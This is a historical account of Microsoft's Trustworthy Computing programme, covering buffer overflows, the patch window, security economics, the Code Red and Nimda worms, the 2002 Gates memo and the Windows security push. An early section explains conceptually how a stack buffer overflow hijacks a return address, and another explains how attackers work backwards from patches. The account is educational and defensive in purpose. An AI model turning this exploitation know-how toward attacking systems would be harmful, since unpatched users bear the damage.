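# Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing and the Security Development Lifecycle

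## Software flaws, patches and vendor incentives before 2002

In January 2002, Bill Gates, then chairman of Microsoft, announced a company-wide programme called Trustworthy Computing and told employees to put security ahead of new features. The Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), a set of security tasks for each phase of building software, grew out of the programme and became mandatory at Microsoft in 2004. Both mattered well beyond Microsoft because most personal computers ran its operating system, Windows. Christopher Budd, who handled security reports at Microsoft from 2001, estimates in BetaNews' *10 years after Bill Gates' Trustworthy Computing memo* that two small groups there were responsible for protecting about 90 percent of the people on the internet.

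Those groups dealt with vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker make software do things its owner does not allow. Most bugs are only a nuisance, but a programming mistake can give an attacker control of a whole machine.

### One buffer overflow

Suppose a mail server written in the C programming language asks for a username. The programmer expects short names and reserves a 64-byte stretch of memory, called a buffer. While the login routine runs, the buffer is in a region of memory called the stack. The return address, where the processor continues when the routine finishes, is a few bytes further along the stack. C does not check whether data fits the space reserved for it. If the routine copies the name until the input ends, a name that is too long overwrites the memory after the buffer.

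On a 32-bit machine, for example, an attacker might send a "username" of 72 bytes. The first 64 bytes contain machine instructions, such as code to open a command prompt that the attacker can use remotely. The next four overwrite a saved value that the attack doesn't need. The last four replace the return address with the address of the buffer. When the routine finishes, the processor reads the return address, jumps into the buffer and runs the attacker's instructions with all the mail server's privileges.

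*Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) describes a mail server from the University of Washington whose login process overflowed on a long username, so an attacker did not need an account. Code that takes advantage of a vulnerability is called an exploit. Because a program can send the long username automatically, an attacker can also write a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine without anyone's help.

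The repair is often a single line that checks the length before copying. It is harder to find every place that lacks the line, and engineers have two main ways to automate the search. Static analysis means searching code for flaws with a tool, without running it. Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of malformed inputs, such as absurdly long usernames, to provoke failures. A third kind of defence, called a mitigation, makes a remaining vulnerability harder to exploit without removing it. In this period Microsoft added a mitigation called GS to its C++ compiler as an option. GS puts a check value between the buffer and the return address and stops the program if the value has changed. Stopping a mail server still disrupts its users, but does much less harm than letting an attacker control it. Steve Lipner, who ran security response at Microsoft, told David Stevenson of CODE Magazine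 in 2002 that GS does not prevent overruns, but turns an attempted takeover into an error.

### From discovery to an installed fix

A vulnerability can go unnoticed for years after the product ships. Whoever finds it can keep it secret and exploit it, report it to the vendor, or publish it. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, a later paper on the value of hunting for flaws, calls the stage of secret use "private exploitation." Around 2000, publishing usually meant posting to Bugtraq, a public mailing list for the details of vulnerabilities.

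If the vendor gets a report of a flaw, its engineers have to reproduce the problem, write a correction, test it and release it as a security update, or patch. Microsoft announced each patch in a security bulletin. A patch protects a machine only after the owner hears of it and installs it, and careful organisations test it first because patches sometimes break things. Bruce Schneier, a security writer quoted in Linux Today's *Closing the Window of Exposure*, called the whole interval a window of exposure and insisted that it closes only when the patch is installed.

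Arbaugh and his co-authors could partly measure how long flaws stayed open to attack. They studied the three vulnerabilities with the most incidents between 1996 and 1999 in the files of the CERT Coordination Center, a US clearing house for security reports. The first was in phf, a directory-lookup script that came with popular web servers. Jennifer Myers published the flaw on 5 February 1996, and advisories with corrections followed within weeks. A ready-made exploit appeared in June. Intrusions climbed steeply from August and went on until November 1998. Another of the three flaws, in BIND, the software that translates internet names into numerical addresses, was exploited for a shorter period, but successful attacks continued for about six months after a fix existed.

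Arbaugh and colleagues concluded that intrusions rose more sharply when someone automated an exploit than when someone disclosed the flaw, and that administrators could have prevented almost all the reported intrusions by installing patches that were already available. They concede that their data are limited because only some victims report intrusions, and those victims stop reporting a flaw once they lose interest in it. The data would also rarely include intruders skilled enough to use unknown vulnerabilities. The findings therefore apply to common attacks, which were the ones most customers faced.

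A patch reveals the flaw it fixes, even if the vendor leaves the details out of the announcement. It replaces some of a program's files with corrected ones, and anybody can compare the two versions. If the new version of a login routine contains a length check that the old one lacked, an experienced programmer can find where the old version copied input without checking its length and work out an input that causes an overflow. From the day the patch is released, attackers can use this information against any machine whose owner has not yet installed it.

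The history of a second overflow in the University of Washington's mail server is consistent with this pattern. On 10 July 1998 the university announced a fix but withheld the details. Six days later an anonymous post to Bugtraq supplied the details and a working exploit. Nobody has shown that the poster worked from the fix. Administrators had six days to install the fix before an exploit was public.

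### Why vendors underinvested

Shipping fewer flaws would have been better for everyone, and engineers knew a good deal about how to avoid them. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, gave the best-known explanation of why vendors did not do so in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), where he argued that insecurity owes at least as much to bad incentives as to bad technology. In a later memoir, *Security Economics*, he notes that people sometimes date a whole discipline from his talk presenting the paper, though he thinks the story is more complicated.

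Anderson begins with cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong, whereas in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. American banks spent less on security than European ones but suffered much less fraud, because they bore the losses and so spent the money more effectively. Anderson generalises that trouble can be expected wherever the party able to protect a system is not the one that suffers when it fails.

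Buyers have trouble judging how secure software is. Anderson explains the effect with a model from the economist George Akerlof, known as the market for lemons. A town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, the lemons, worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which. A buyer who thinks the odds are even will offer $2,000, but no owner of a good car will sell at that price. Only lemons come to market, and once buyers notice, the price drops to $1,000. Anderson applied this model to security products and components, then extended it to software in general in a later paper with Tyler Moore. TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007) quotes their argument that most users cannot tell good security from bad, so developers get no reward for strengthening their code. A vendor who spends six months removing overflows releases the product six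 months late, and buyers see no difference.

Anderson explains why independent testing often did not help. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products, the vendor chose and paid the evaluator, and so had a reason to shop around for the most lenient one.

Delay was the larger cost for software vendors. Their markets tend to end up with one dominant firm because a program becomes more valuable as more people use it, the first copy costs millions and the next almost nothing, and customers who have built their work around one system find it expensive to switch. Getting in early decides which firm dominates. Anderson describes the resulting policy as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". He thought it perfectly rational, although cynics attributed it to Bill Gates's character.

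Microsoft was also competing for other companies' programmers, since people buy an operating system for the applications that run on it. Strict security rules make applications harder to write. Anderson points out that Windows 95 and 98 had little security, and that Windows NT, the business version, had proper access controls, but most applications bypassed them by running with full administrator privileges. He argues that this was deliberate, because mandatory security would have made the platform less attractive to the developers Microsoft most needed.

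Most of the losses from software flaws fell on someone other than the vendor. Standard software licences disclaimed warranties and capped damages, so a company whose server was compromised through an overflow had little hope of recovering anything from the vendor. Governments did not set out to change this until the 2020s. Some losses fell on third parties, as in early 2000, when attackers used large numbers of hijacked computers to flood well-known websites with traffic. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's point that the owners of such machines might happily pay $100 for anti-virus software to protect themselves, but would be unlikely to pay even $1 to stop their computers from attacking Amazon.

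Even a vendor with better incentives would have been at a statistical disadvantage to attackers. Anderson imagines that Windows 2000 contains a million bugs, each of which turns up on average once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one. A defender who tests for 10 million hours a year will find far more, but will probably miss that one. (Anderson gives the defender 100,000 bugs and a 10 percent chance of having found the attacker's. His inputs actually give 10,000 and 1 percent, which strengthens the point.) He suggests three things that might help the defender. If only one bug in a hundred matters for security, the attacker would need a hundred helpers. A single change to a compiler might remove a whole class of flaws. The vendor could also keep the security-critical part of the system small enough to check completely, but Anderson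 thought this unlikely because developers would dislike it.

Anderson offers explanations and toy models, without figures for what any vendor spent on security or what the spending achieved. The same reasoning would apply to most software companies of the time. It suggests that failures might push a vendor to act if they were so public that even buyers who cannot judge code noticed them.

### Microsoft around 2000

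Microsoft's habits at the turn of the century, including its default settings, match much of this account. According to OODA Loop's *Windows Server 2003* (2003), "everything on" was among the biggest criticisms of Windows 2000. The installation switched on IIS, Microsoft's web server, along with an internet printing service that almost nobody needed and sample files that anonymous visitors could reach. Microsoft later admitted that it had typically enabled a feature if there was any chance that a customer might want it. Other vendors did the same, and OODA Loop names Solaris, Sun's version of Unix, as an example. The practice saved customers trouble but enlarged the attack surface, the parts of a system that an attacker can reach, such as open ports, running services and the code that reads incoming files. A flaw in the printing service endangered even customers who had never used it. Michael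 Howard, a Microsoft security engineer, later argued in *Attack Surface* that most code eventually fails, so a vendor must also limit how much of it is exposed.

Microsoft released updates whenever they were ready. Helm's *Security Update* (2000) lists the patches it issued between 10 December 1999 and 21 January 2000, including one shared by two bulletins. Administrators sometimes had to install a patch twice, as when Microsoft re-released one for its web server in June 2000. Without a schedule, they could not plan testing and installation, which were very important according to Arbaugh's evidence.

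In January 2000, Microsoft relaunched its Security Response Center, which handled reports of flaws, and promised to respond to every report within 24 hours (Microsoft, 2000). Lipner recalls in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft's Steve Lipner* that the team had two people, including him, when he arrived, and five or six by the summer of 2000. By then it was receiving close to 100 messages a day, according to *Microsoft Security Exec Sees Improvements* (Anthes, 2000). Lipner told Anthes that many of the complaints concerned attacks that existing patches would have stopped. This was probably true, but it also suited Microsoft because it shifted the burden to customers.

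Microsoft also had to work on its relations with the people who found flaws. Microsoft Security Response Center's *Reporting Security Issues to Microsoft* (2000), a post to Bugtraq, answered finders who said they had written to Microsoft and heard nothing. The centre said it had no record of most of those reports and suspected they had gone to other addresses in the company. Two months earlier, at three in the morning, it had apologised on the same list for leaving a finder's name out of a bulletin. The omission mattered because public thanks were most of what a finder got for reporting privately.

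All of this dealt with flaws that had already shipped. The Secure Windows Initiative, which Lipner dates to early 2000 and Howard to 2001, was meant to prevent them. It began with two or three people who were supposed to read all the code in Windows and report the security bugs. Anderson put Windows 2000 at 35 million lines, or about 12 million lines for each of three readers. Lipner later called the plan "completely naive", and the team turned to teaching and advice.

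Howard's *Inside the Secure Windows Initiative* (dated January 2000, though it describes events of 2001) explains how the initiative worked. On a Security Review Day, a product group spent the morning learning about overruns, weak cryptography and needless privileges. Its members then looked for these problems in their own product and sorted the results with the initiative's team in the afternoon. The team trained more than 3,000 people in a year and answered over 50 emails a day. It reviewed code line by line for subtle bugs, perhaps ten pages at a time. It also fed newly discovered kinds of flaw into two analysis tools from Microsoft's research division: PREfix, which simulated a program's execution and needed an expert to run it, and PREfast, a lighter tool that developers could use before submitting their code.

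In a recollection that Gupta (2022) published in *Celebrating 20 Years of Trustworthy Computing*, Howard says this approach worked well with individual teams but could not scale to the whole company. The Secure Windows Initiative was also in effect a consultancy, so the product groups still had to do the fixing. When Budd joined the response centre in April 2001, it belonged to the marketing organisation for Windows Server, which he says was the only group that saw the value of fixing reported vulnerabilities. Other groups resisted strongly enough that he and his colleagues kept a list of the usual excuses, including "No one's found it so far, no one's going to find it". A few months after he joined, Code Red was spreading through Microsoft's web server.

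## 2001: Code Red, Nimda and the pressure on Microsoft

Code Red exploited a buffer overflow in the part of IIS, Microsoft's web server, that handled requests for its indexing service. Riley Hassell discovered the flaw, according to CAIDA's *Code-Red Worms*, and the security company eEye published it on 18 June 2001. Microsoft issued a patch the same month. The worm appeared on 12 July, so administrators had about two weeks or more to install the patch.

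### A change of seed

Each copy of the worm ran 100 tasks in parallel. Ninety-nine of them picked internet addresses at random and tried the exploit on each, and the last sometimes defaced the server's web pages. The worm spread from the 1st to the 19th of each month and then switched to flooding the White House website with traffic. It existed only in memory, so restarting the machine removed it, but another copy could reinfect the machine until someone installed the patch.

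The first version of Code Red spread slowly because of a mistake in how it picked random addresses to attack, as *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) explains. A computer generates "random" numbers by applying a fixed formula to a starting value called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same list. Every copy of the first version used the same seeds, so each newly infected machine began with addresses that earlier copies had already tried. On 19 July, at about 10:00 UTC, a version with a varying seed appeared. Each copy of this version searched a different set of addresses, so every new infection sped up the search.

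The attack on the White House website failed. *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)* (Moore and Shannon, 2001) explains that the attack was trivially easy to disable because the worm targeted the site's numerical address instead of its name and first checked that a web server was answering there.

### Counting the infected machines

CAIDA, a research centre in San Diego that measures internet traffic, was already recording unsolicited traffic to a block containing 1/256 of all internet addresses. Nobody had a good reason to request web pages from nonexistent machines, so such requests came from the worm or from people scanning for targets. An infected machine tried about 11 random addresses a second, so it would hit the block roughly every 23 seconds. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and claffy counted a machine as infected if it sent at least two of these requests, and added data from two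 smaller blocks at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

The researchers counted 359,104 infected machines in less than 14 hours, with new infections peaking at more than 2,000 a minute. Nobody knows how long the peak lasted, because at about that time the university installed a filter to relieve congestion and cut off the main monitor. The total is a lower bound for the day, since the researchers saw only a sample of the worm's traffic. Over longer periods the same method overcounts infected machines, because many internet providers give a customer a new address at each connection. Two million addresses sent out the worm between 2 and 16 August, but no more than about 143,000 were active in any ten-minute period.

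The worm also infected many computers that were not professionally run web servers. In August the number of infected machines rose at around eight in the morning, local time, and fell as people shut down their computers to go home. Moore and colleagues suspect that these were office desktops whose users did not know they were running a web server. If so, Microsoft's practice of switching features on by default had helped the worm spread, and security bulletins about IIS did little for users who did not know they had it.

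### The spread model

Staniford and colleagues described the outbreak with an equation that epidemiologists also use. Let *a* be the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, and let *K* be the number of others that one infected machine can find and infect per hour at the start. As the worm spreads, a fraction *a* of the vulnerable machines it finds already have it, so each copy infects only *K*(1 − *a*) new ones per hour. Multiplying by the share already infected gives

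da/dt = K a(1 − a)

While *a* is small, the number of infected machines doubles every (ln 2)/*K* hours. Growth is fastest when the worm has infected half the vulnerable machines, then slows as fewer targets remain. The model leaves out patching and firewalls and assumes that all machines scan equally fast.

Staniford and colleagues fitted the model to scanning traffic recorded at one site on 19 July and got a *K* of about 1.8, which means infections double every 23 minutes at first. At that rate, going from one machine to 359,000 would take about 18.5 doublings, or 7.1 hours. Because growth slows, only half the machines in the model are infected by then, at about 17:05 UTC if the worm started from one machine at 10:00. The fitted curve puts the halfway point at 16:54. The model's fastest growth is about 2,700 machines a minute, reasonably close to CAIDA's figure.

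A doubling time of 23 minutes fits the day of the Code Red outbreak better than the often quoted 37 minutes. At 37 minutes, 18.5 doublings would take 11.4 hours, which still fits within the 14-hour outbreak, but the halfway point would fall after 21:00 UTC and infections would peak at about 1,700 machines a minute. At either speed, an administrator who started looking for the patch when the news broke was probably too late. The worm infected many machines while their owners were installing the patch.

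### Repairs and costs

The worm was due to start spreading again on 1 August, and the media covered this heavily. From 24 July to 28 August, Moore and colleagues tested 10,000 randomly chosen machines a day from the 359,000 to see whether their owners had patched them. The number of patched machines rose by only about 1.5 percent a day until the end of July. After the worm came back, the patched share went from 32 to 64 percent. By 14 August about two thirds of the infected machines in the United Kingdom had the patch, but only 13 percent of those in China did.

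Staniford and colleagues estimated the repairs from *K*, which falls in proportion to the number of vulnerable machines because a worm that scans at random finds fewer victims when fewer exist. On 1 August *K* was about 0.7, which implies that the number of vulnerable machines had fallen to slightly under 40 percent of July's level. CAIDA's survey found a smaller improvement. Owners who disconnected their servers or put them behind a firewall may account for part of the gap, since they lowered *K* without installing the patch.

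The usual estimate of the damage, $2.6 billion, is at best correct to within an order of magnitude. It comes from a research firm, Computer Economics, and Moore and colleagues cite it without explaining how the firm calculated it. It also covers Code Red II, a later worm. Divided among the 359,000 machines infected in July, it comes to about $7,200 each, which is a lot for a worm that a restart removed, though staff time could have been expensive. Moore and Shannon had written within days of the July outbreak that "little damage was actually inflicted", although they noted that the worm's traffic also crashed printers, routers and modems.

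### Nimda

Code Red II, released on 4 August, was a new program that exploited the same flaw. It installed a back door that let anybody control the machine. It aimed seven out of eight infection attempts at addresses close to its own, so once inside a company's network it could spread quickly behind the firewall.

Nimda followed on 18 September. CERT/CC's *CERT Advisory CA-2001-26 Nimda Worm* (2001), issued the same day, lists five routes of spread:

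- Nimda scanned for IIS servers with another flaw, which let a web request reach programs outside the website's own folders.
- It looked for back doors that Code Red II and an earlier worm had left behind.
- It emailed itself to addresses it found on the machine. The message labelled the attached program as a sound file, and mail software that relied on older versions of Internet Explorer ran it as soon as the user opened or previewed the message.
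- It copied itself into shared folders on the local network.
- It added a script to the pages of infected web servers, so that visitors' browsers downloaded the worm.

The combination worked because many firewalls that blocked scanning let email through. At Lawrence Berkeley, Staniford and colleagues saw Nimda's probes rise from almost none to nearly 100 a second in half an hour. CERT/CC advised that the only safe way to recover was to erase the disk and reinstall everything. Patches for the server and browser flaws already existed, but companies now had to patch desktops as well as web servers, and one unpatched machine could let the worm in.

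### What analysts, insurers and large companies said

Gartner, a technology analyst firm with many large corporate clients, responded within days. In a note, its analyst John Pescatore recommended that companies hit by both Code Red and Nimda "immediately investigate alternatives to IIS" (quoted in Bekker, 2001). He complained that patches arrived almost weekly and made IIS expensive to run. He expected more worms until Microsoft released a completely rewritten version, which he did not foresee before the end of 2002.

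The press made this advice sound stronger. According to eWeek's *Gartner Recommends Against Microsoft IIS*, Pescatore thought such companies should "quit using" IIS at once, and The Register's headline was "Ditch Microsoft IIS now, says Gartner". Microsoft's spokesman called the recommendation extreme and told eWeek that Nimda had not hurt companies that had installed all the patches. Mullen (2001), in *Can IIS flourish post-Gartner?*, also warned against a knee-jerk reaction and urged companies to train their administrators. These objections have some merit, as the patches did work, but Microsoft had also failed to keep up with patching. Code Red infected windowsupdate.microsoft.com, its own site for distributing updates, and Moore and colleagues found that Microsoft owned the networks with the most infected machines.

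J.S. Wurzler Underwriting Managers, an early seller of insurance against hacking, charged clients who used Windows NT on the internet 5 to 15 percent more, as eWeek's *Insurer Considers Microsoft NT High-Risk* (2001) reported in May, before Code Red. It extended the surcharge to IIS that summer. The firm relied on more than 400 security analyses, but it explained the surcharge by saying that administrators of open-source systems tended to be better trained and to stay longer in their jobs. It gave discounts to Microsoft users who could prove that they patched promptly. eWeek's *Insurer* found no other company doing the same in August, and Chubb, a much larger insurer, said after Nimda that it would still cover IIS users with good security. The surcharge is therefore weak evidence of pressure from the insurance industry.

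Evidence about large customers is patchy. Prettejohn (2001), in *October 2001 Netcraft Web Server Survey*, repeats a claim from a competitor's marketing material that IBM and Hewlett-Packard had banned IIS from internet-facing machines. He checked and found IIS on only three of several hundred IBM sites, but on plenty of Hewlett-Packard's. CAIDA counted 136 military and 213 civilian US government addresses among the victims, but this doesn't show that government bodies threatened to buy elsewhere.

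Microsoft took the complaints seriously. In late September and early October, its Windows division reviewed its security tools and programmes and held conference calls with key customers around the world (Cherry, 2001, *Get Secure, Stay Secure*).

### What customers did

Netcraft, a British company, surveyed millions of websites every month to find out what software they ran. *Netcraft Web Server Survey September* (Smith, 2001) quotes the company's finding that at least 150,000 IIS sites, on 80,000 addresses, had disappeared after Code Red. Only about 2,000 of those addresses were running a competing server. Netcraft thought most owners had taken their sites down or blocked outside access, though some might have moved to a competitor at a new address.

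Prettejohn counted another 131,417 sites that left IIS in October, mostly for Apache, a free competitor. That was about 1.5 percent of all IIS sites, and sites new to IIS more than replaced them. The table gives Microsoft's share of web servers in 2001 for all sites and for "active" sites, a narrower count meant to leave out unused domain names.

| Month | All sites | Active sites |
|---|---|---|
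| September | 27.46% | 30.00% |
| October | 28.99% | 28.49% |
| November | 29.74% | 26.40% |
| December | 30.75% | 26.62% |

Netcraft (2001) attributed the fall in active sites mainly to Homestead, a host of free websites that had shut many users out until they paid, so the fall is weak evidence that Gartner's advice drove sites away from IIS. The rise in the other column is also weak evidence of confidence in IIS, because it came mainly from a few companies that hosted huge numbers of sites. In these months Microsoft faced a threat to its web-server business much more than an actual loss.

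Customers did patch their servers. Netcraft also tested the security of IIS sites that handled encrypted transactions, and the share vulnerable to Code Red dropped from 35 percent in July to 2 percent in August. Prettejohn attributes the drop to the worm and to Microsoft's first cumulative patch, which fixed several older flaws. In October, however, 11 percent of the sites tested had a back door of the kind Code Red II installed. The samples were small (the percentages suggest about 170 sites in July and 81 in October), so only the large changes are meaningful.

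### The flaw in Windows XP

Microsoft released Windows XP on 25 October 2001. Eight weeks later it published *Unchecked Buffer in Universal Plug and Play can Lead to System Compromise* (2001), a bulletin about another buffer overflow that eEye had found. Universal Plug and Play lets a computer discover printers and other devices on a network. A device announces itself with a short message, and the flaw was in the code that read these messages. That code ran with full system privileges, so an attacker could take over every vulnerable computer on a local network, possibly hundreds, with one broadcast message.

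XP's built-in firewall blocked messages sent directly from elsewhere on the internet, but it did not turn on automatically for users who had upgraded from an older Windows with an existing connection or had set up their connection by hand. Windows ME also contained the vulnerable feature, but it was off unless the computer's manufacturer had enabled it. In XP the feature was on by default, and Microsoft told users in the bulletin that all XP systems were vulnerable in their default configurations. This time Microsoft could not blame administrators for neglecting a patch, because it released the patch with the bulletin.

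Route Fifty's *When software development produces a lemon, make lemonade*, a retrospective published twelve years after the Gates memo, links this flaw to a story told by Matt Thomlinson, a Microsoft security executive, in which so many customers called that Microsoft bussed engineers from around its campus to the call centre. The link is doubtful, because Thomlinson describes helping callers clean their systems, which fits a worm outbreak better than the announcement of a flaw. The bulletin on the flaw did, however, come less than four weeks before Gates sent his memo.

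## 2002: the Gates memo and the Windows security push

Gates sent his memo to every full-time employee on Tuesday, 15 January 2002. The whole text was public within days, and The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed it beneath a mocking introduction. Gates wrote to the company about its highest priority every few years, and earlier memos had dealt with the internet and with .NET, Microsoft's new platform for programs that exchange data over the web. The new priority was Trustworthy Computing, by which he meant computing that people could take for granted, as they do electricity, water and the telephone.

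### What Gates asked for

Gates's three aims were availability (systems recover from failures on their own), security (systems protect the data they hold) and privacy (users control how others use that data). He defined them loosely, and his paragraph on security hardly mentions the kind of flaw that Code Red exploited. Elsewhere in the memo, he asked for designs that would greatly reduce the number of flaws and for fixes that reach customers automatically.

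Gates also told employees that whenever they had to choose between adding a feature and resolving a security issue, "we need to choose security". The rule covered every stage of development and every kind of software. Budd, the former security-response employee, recalls in BetaNews that he and his colleagues used the memo against people whose main concern was revenue and growth. He adds that it gave equal weight to both sides, which is weaker than what Gates wrote but probably closer to how managers actually decided.

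The memo is as much about .NET as about security. Gates opened by writing that making .NET trustworthy mattered more than any other part of the company's work, because otherwise people would not be willing or able to use the rest. He praised Visual Studio .NET, a new Microsoft programming tool, as a foundation for secure code. He also worried about reputation, since a flaw in one product changed how customers saw the whole company. This was a good reason for a company-wide rule, because a product group that shipped early kept the benefit while the other groups shared the damage to Microsoft's name.

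Gates set no target for the number of vulnerabilities, no deadline and no measure of progress. The Associated Press reported at the time that raises and bonuses would depend on how secure products were, but the memo contains nothing about pay. In March, Craig Mundie, the chief technology officer whose group had worked out the idea with Gates, told eWeek in *Trusting in Microsoft* (2002) that Microsoft would not measure its progress by bug counts, vulnerability reports or privacy breaches. This was reasonable, because a company that searches harder finds more bugs, but he offered customers no other measure.

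Microsoft's later accounts describe four pillars of Trustworthy Computing: security, privacy, reliability and business integrity. In recollections Microsoft published for the memo's twentieth anniversary, Howard says Mundie had four pillars in mind before Gates wrote the memo. Gates used all four in an email to customers on 18 July 2002, a copy of which reached KCLUG (2002), a Linux users' mailing list. Business integrity meant taking responsibility for problems with products and being open with customers. Gates had only touched on business practices in the January memo.

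### Work already under way

Michael Cherry, an analyst who followed Microsoft, counted Trustworthy Computing as the company's third security initiative in a year. In *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing* (2002), he judged it more likely to succeed than the other two because it came from the company's top leadership and covered every product group.

Microsoft had announced its previous security initiative, the Strategic Technology Protection Program, on 3 October 2001, two weeks after Nimda appeared. According to Microsoft (2001), account managers would contact large customers, security support would be free, and patches would come in packages that install in one step. Lipner told Stevenson that the programme also produced the IIS Lockdown Tool, the Baseline Security Analyzer, which checked security, and a service that let a company run its own copy of Windows Update. At the launch,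 the head of the Windows division accepted that an industry leader had a special obligation to protect customers' data. Cherry contrasted this with Microsoft's apparent earlier view that it was attacked more only because it was a larger target. The programme helped customers secure existing products but did not change how Microsoft wrote new ones.

The team behind the .NET runtime took the more drastic step of pausing development to work only on security. The runtime runs .NET programs and checks their use of memory so that they cannot contain ordinary buffer overflows. A flaw in the runtime itself could therefore undermine a great many programs. In October 2001 the team asked Howard to look at some security bugs it had found. The bugs were striking enough to prompt the pause, during which the team trained everybody and looked for more bugs until it thought the product was fit to ship. Lipner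 says the team had between one and two thousand people and did the work mainly in November and December.

Howard and his colleague David LeBlanc had meanwhile written a book, *Writing Secure Code*, because product groups kept asking them the same basic questions. Copies arrived in December. That month Howard spent two hours explaining vulnerabilities to Gates and gave him a copy. Gates emailed the following Monday to say he had read the book and loved it. The story shows that Gates took a personal interest in the details, but not that the meeting changed his mind, since he mentions in the memo that he had worked with Mundie's group for "the past few months".

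Lipner's team drew up a similar plan for Windows in December and got senior managers to agree to it, so the memo did not start the Windows push. Lipner recalls in Infosecurity Magazine that the approval was rather vague, and that "nobody had ever said yes, but nobody had ever said no". The memo mattered more for the rest of the company. He told Stevenson that security work in every development group "simply wouldn't have happened" without the wider initiative.

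### Two months on Windows

In the last week of January, about four people, including Howard, trained everyone who contributed to Windows. Program managers, developers and testers took separate courses. Normal development stopped on 1 February.

Richard Purcell, head of Microsoft's privacy office, announced the halt that day at a conference in Washington. "It's time to get the garage cleaned out," he said, according to Route Fifty. The halt on new code covered the Windows division, though Purcell made it sound company-wide. The teams for Office, SQL Server, Exchange and other products took their turns between March and July, for one to two months each.

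Counts of the people involved differ. The best supported is 8,500, which Gates, the chairman, and Lipner, who ran the push, both gave within months of it. A conference slide, USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002): “Trustworthy Computing*, takes a figure of 7,000 from a New York Times article that appeared before the push began. Infosecurity Magazine's *Worms and Wildly Insecure Software*, a summary of Microsoft's own oral history, gives 9,000. Lipner also said that the team filled a room for about 950 people ten times, which would make 9,500.

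The push started with threat modeling, a structured way to identify what could go wrong in a design and decide what to do about it. Each group assessed how exposed its component was and how badly it could fail, then used that assessment to decide what to examine first. *Security Coding Halt, New Hires* (Cherry, 2002) reports that program managers reviewed the specifications of their features, developers reviewed code, and testers reviewed their test plans and attacked the product. Sample code got the highest priority, although it does not run as part of Windows, because outside programmers copy it into their own applications with as few changes as possible. A mistake there would spread to products that Microsoft could not patch.

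Lipner's team built a database in which a named developer had to sign off every file in Windows against a list of checks. In July he told a conference covered by MCP Magazine's *Microsoft Exec* (2002) that if a vulnerability turned up later, Microsoft could go back and ask why. This gave individual developers a new reason to look carefully. Signing off each file separately was less useful against flaws in how two files work together.

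Ten years later, Lipner told Infosecurity Magazine that people don't talk about how chaotic the push was. He said the organisers were only one step ahead of the developers, and their threat modeling was "immature and pretty awful". He thought one of their biggest mistakes was trying to turn everyone into a penetration tester, someone who looks for flaws by attacking a product, because most developers are not good at it.

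The organisers had planned for 30 days. Gates told customers in July that the halt had taken nearly twice as long, and *Inside the Windows security push* (Howard and Lipner, 2003) similarly gives two months. *A Look at Windows .NET Server Security* (Thurrott, 2002) gives 10 to 12 weeks, perhaps because Thurrott included some of the repair work. By the end of March the division had found many flaws and decided on its design changes, but it made most of the changes afterwards as part of normal development.

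Gates put the cost at more than $100 million. Lipner called that figure "probably on the low end" and estimated the effort at 1,400 to 1,500 work years. His estimate is consistent with 8,500 people working for two months, which comes to about 1,417 work years. At $100 million, each work year would have cost roughly $70,000, which looks low for an engineer's salary, benefits and office, so Lipner was probably right about the cost. MCP Magazine's *Viewpoint* (2003) reported that Steve Ballmer, the chief executive, spoke of a $200 million investment in Trustworthy Computing when he launched Windows Server 2003 in April 2003.

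Windows Server 2003, which Microsoft had been calling Windows .NET Server, was the main product of the push. Some of the changes also went into the first service pack (a large bundle of fixes) for Windows XP. Lipner described several of them to Stevenson:

- Features that used to run whether or not the customer needed them were now off until somebody turned them on. Most editions of the new server did not even install IIS unless the administrator asked for it.
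- Many services that had run with full system privileges now ran under restricted accounts, so an attacker who took one over could do less with it.
- Other machines could read a newly shared folder but not change its contents. Lipner found this out when his own computer refused to let him copy files into one.
- Windows now looked for shared program files, called DLLs, in its system folder before the folder a program was working in. An attacker could no longer plant a file with the same name as a system DLL among someone's documents and have Windows load it.
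- Microsoft compiled the whole server with the GS overflow check.

Microsoft calls the practice behind the first three changes "secure by default", which means shipping a product with risky features turned off and only the privileges it needs. All five changes limit the damage from flaws that reviewers miss. This was sensible because the 8,500 reviewers had just been trained and were bound to miss many flaws.

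### The sceptics and their tests

The Register's writer thought Gates had noticed security only because customers would not trust .NET without it. Gates had offered a change to Outlook, Microsoft's email program, as a good example of putting security first. The writer replied that the change had taken years of public humiliation, and that if Gates considered it a job well done, the memo was "another PR smokescreen". There was some reason to suspect that the memo was meant for publicity. Fisher (2002) wrote in *Gates* that it was for employees only and had leaked, but CRN's *Gates Calls For New Focus On Security* reported that it was made available to the media the day after Gates sent it.

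Fisher (2002), in *Microsofts About-Face*, pointed out that Microsoft had made similar promises twice in the previous year and had gone back to putting usability first each time. Fisher also reports that, in the week of the memo, an addressing error kept Windows customers from downloading a critical Internet Explorer patch for five days. Schneier, usually a harsh critic, congratulated Gates and said that real change would make the internet safer.

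Schneier soon explained how he would judge it in *Results, Not Resolutions* (Schneier on Security, 2002), which he wrote with Adam Shostack, another security specialist. The paper makes seven groups of recommendations that outsiders were meant to be able to check, and they cover much of what Gates had left out. The table lists the main requests and what became of them.

| Group | Main requests | What happened |
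|---|---|---|
| Data and code | Keep macros (small programs) out of Office documents; stop email programs running scripts | Partly met: documents can still carry macros, but since 2007 those documents have had their own file types |
| Defaults | Install as few features as possible | Largely met from Windows Server 2003, though Microsoft still installed some features and switched them off |
| Bundled services | Split file sharing from printer sharing, remote editing and the rest | Mostly not met |
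| Resilience | Run servers with fewer privileges; postpone automatic updates; abolish central customer databases | Met on privileges only |
| Transparency | Record more of what the system does; drop the Registry, Windows' central store of settings | The Registry is still there |
| Publication | Publish protocols a year before using them; consider opening the source code to inspection | Microsoft published many protocols in 2008, under antitrust pressure and long after it had put them to use |
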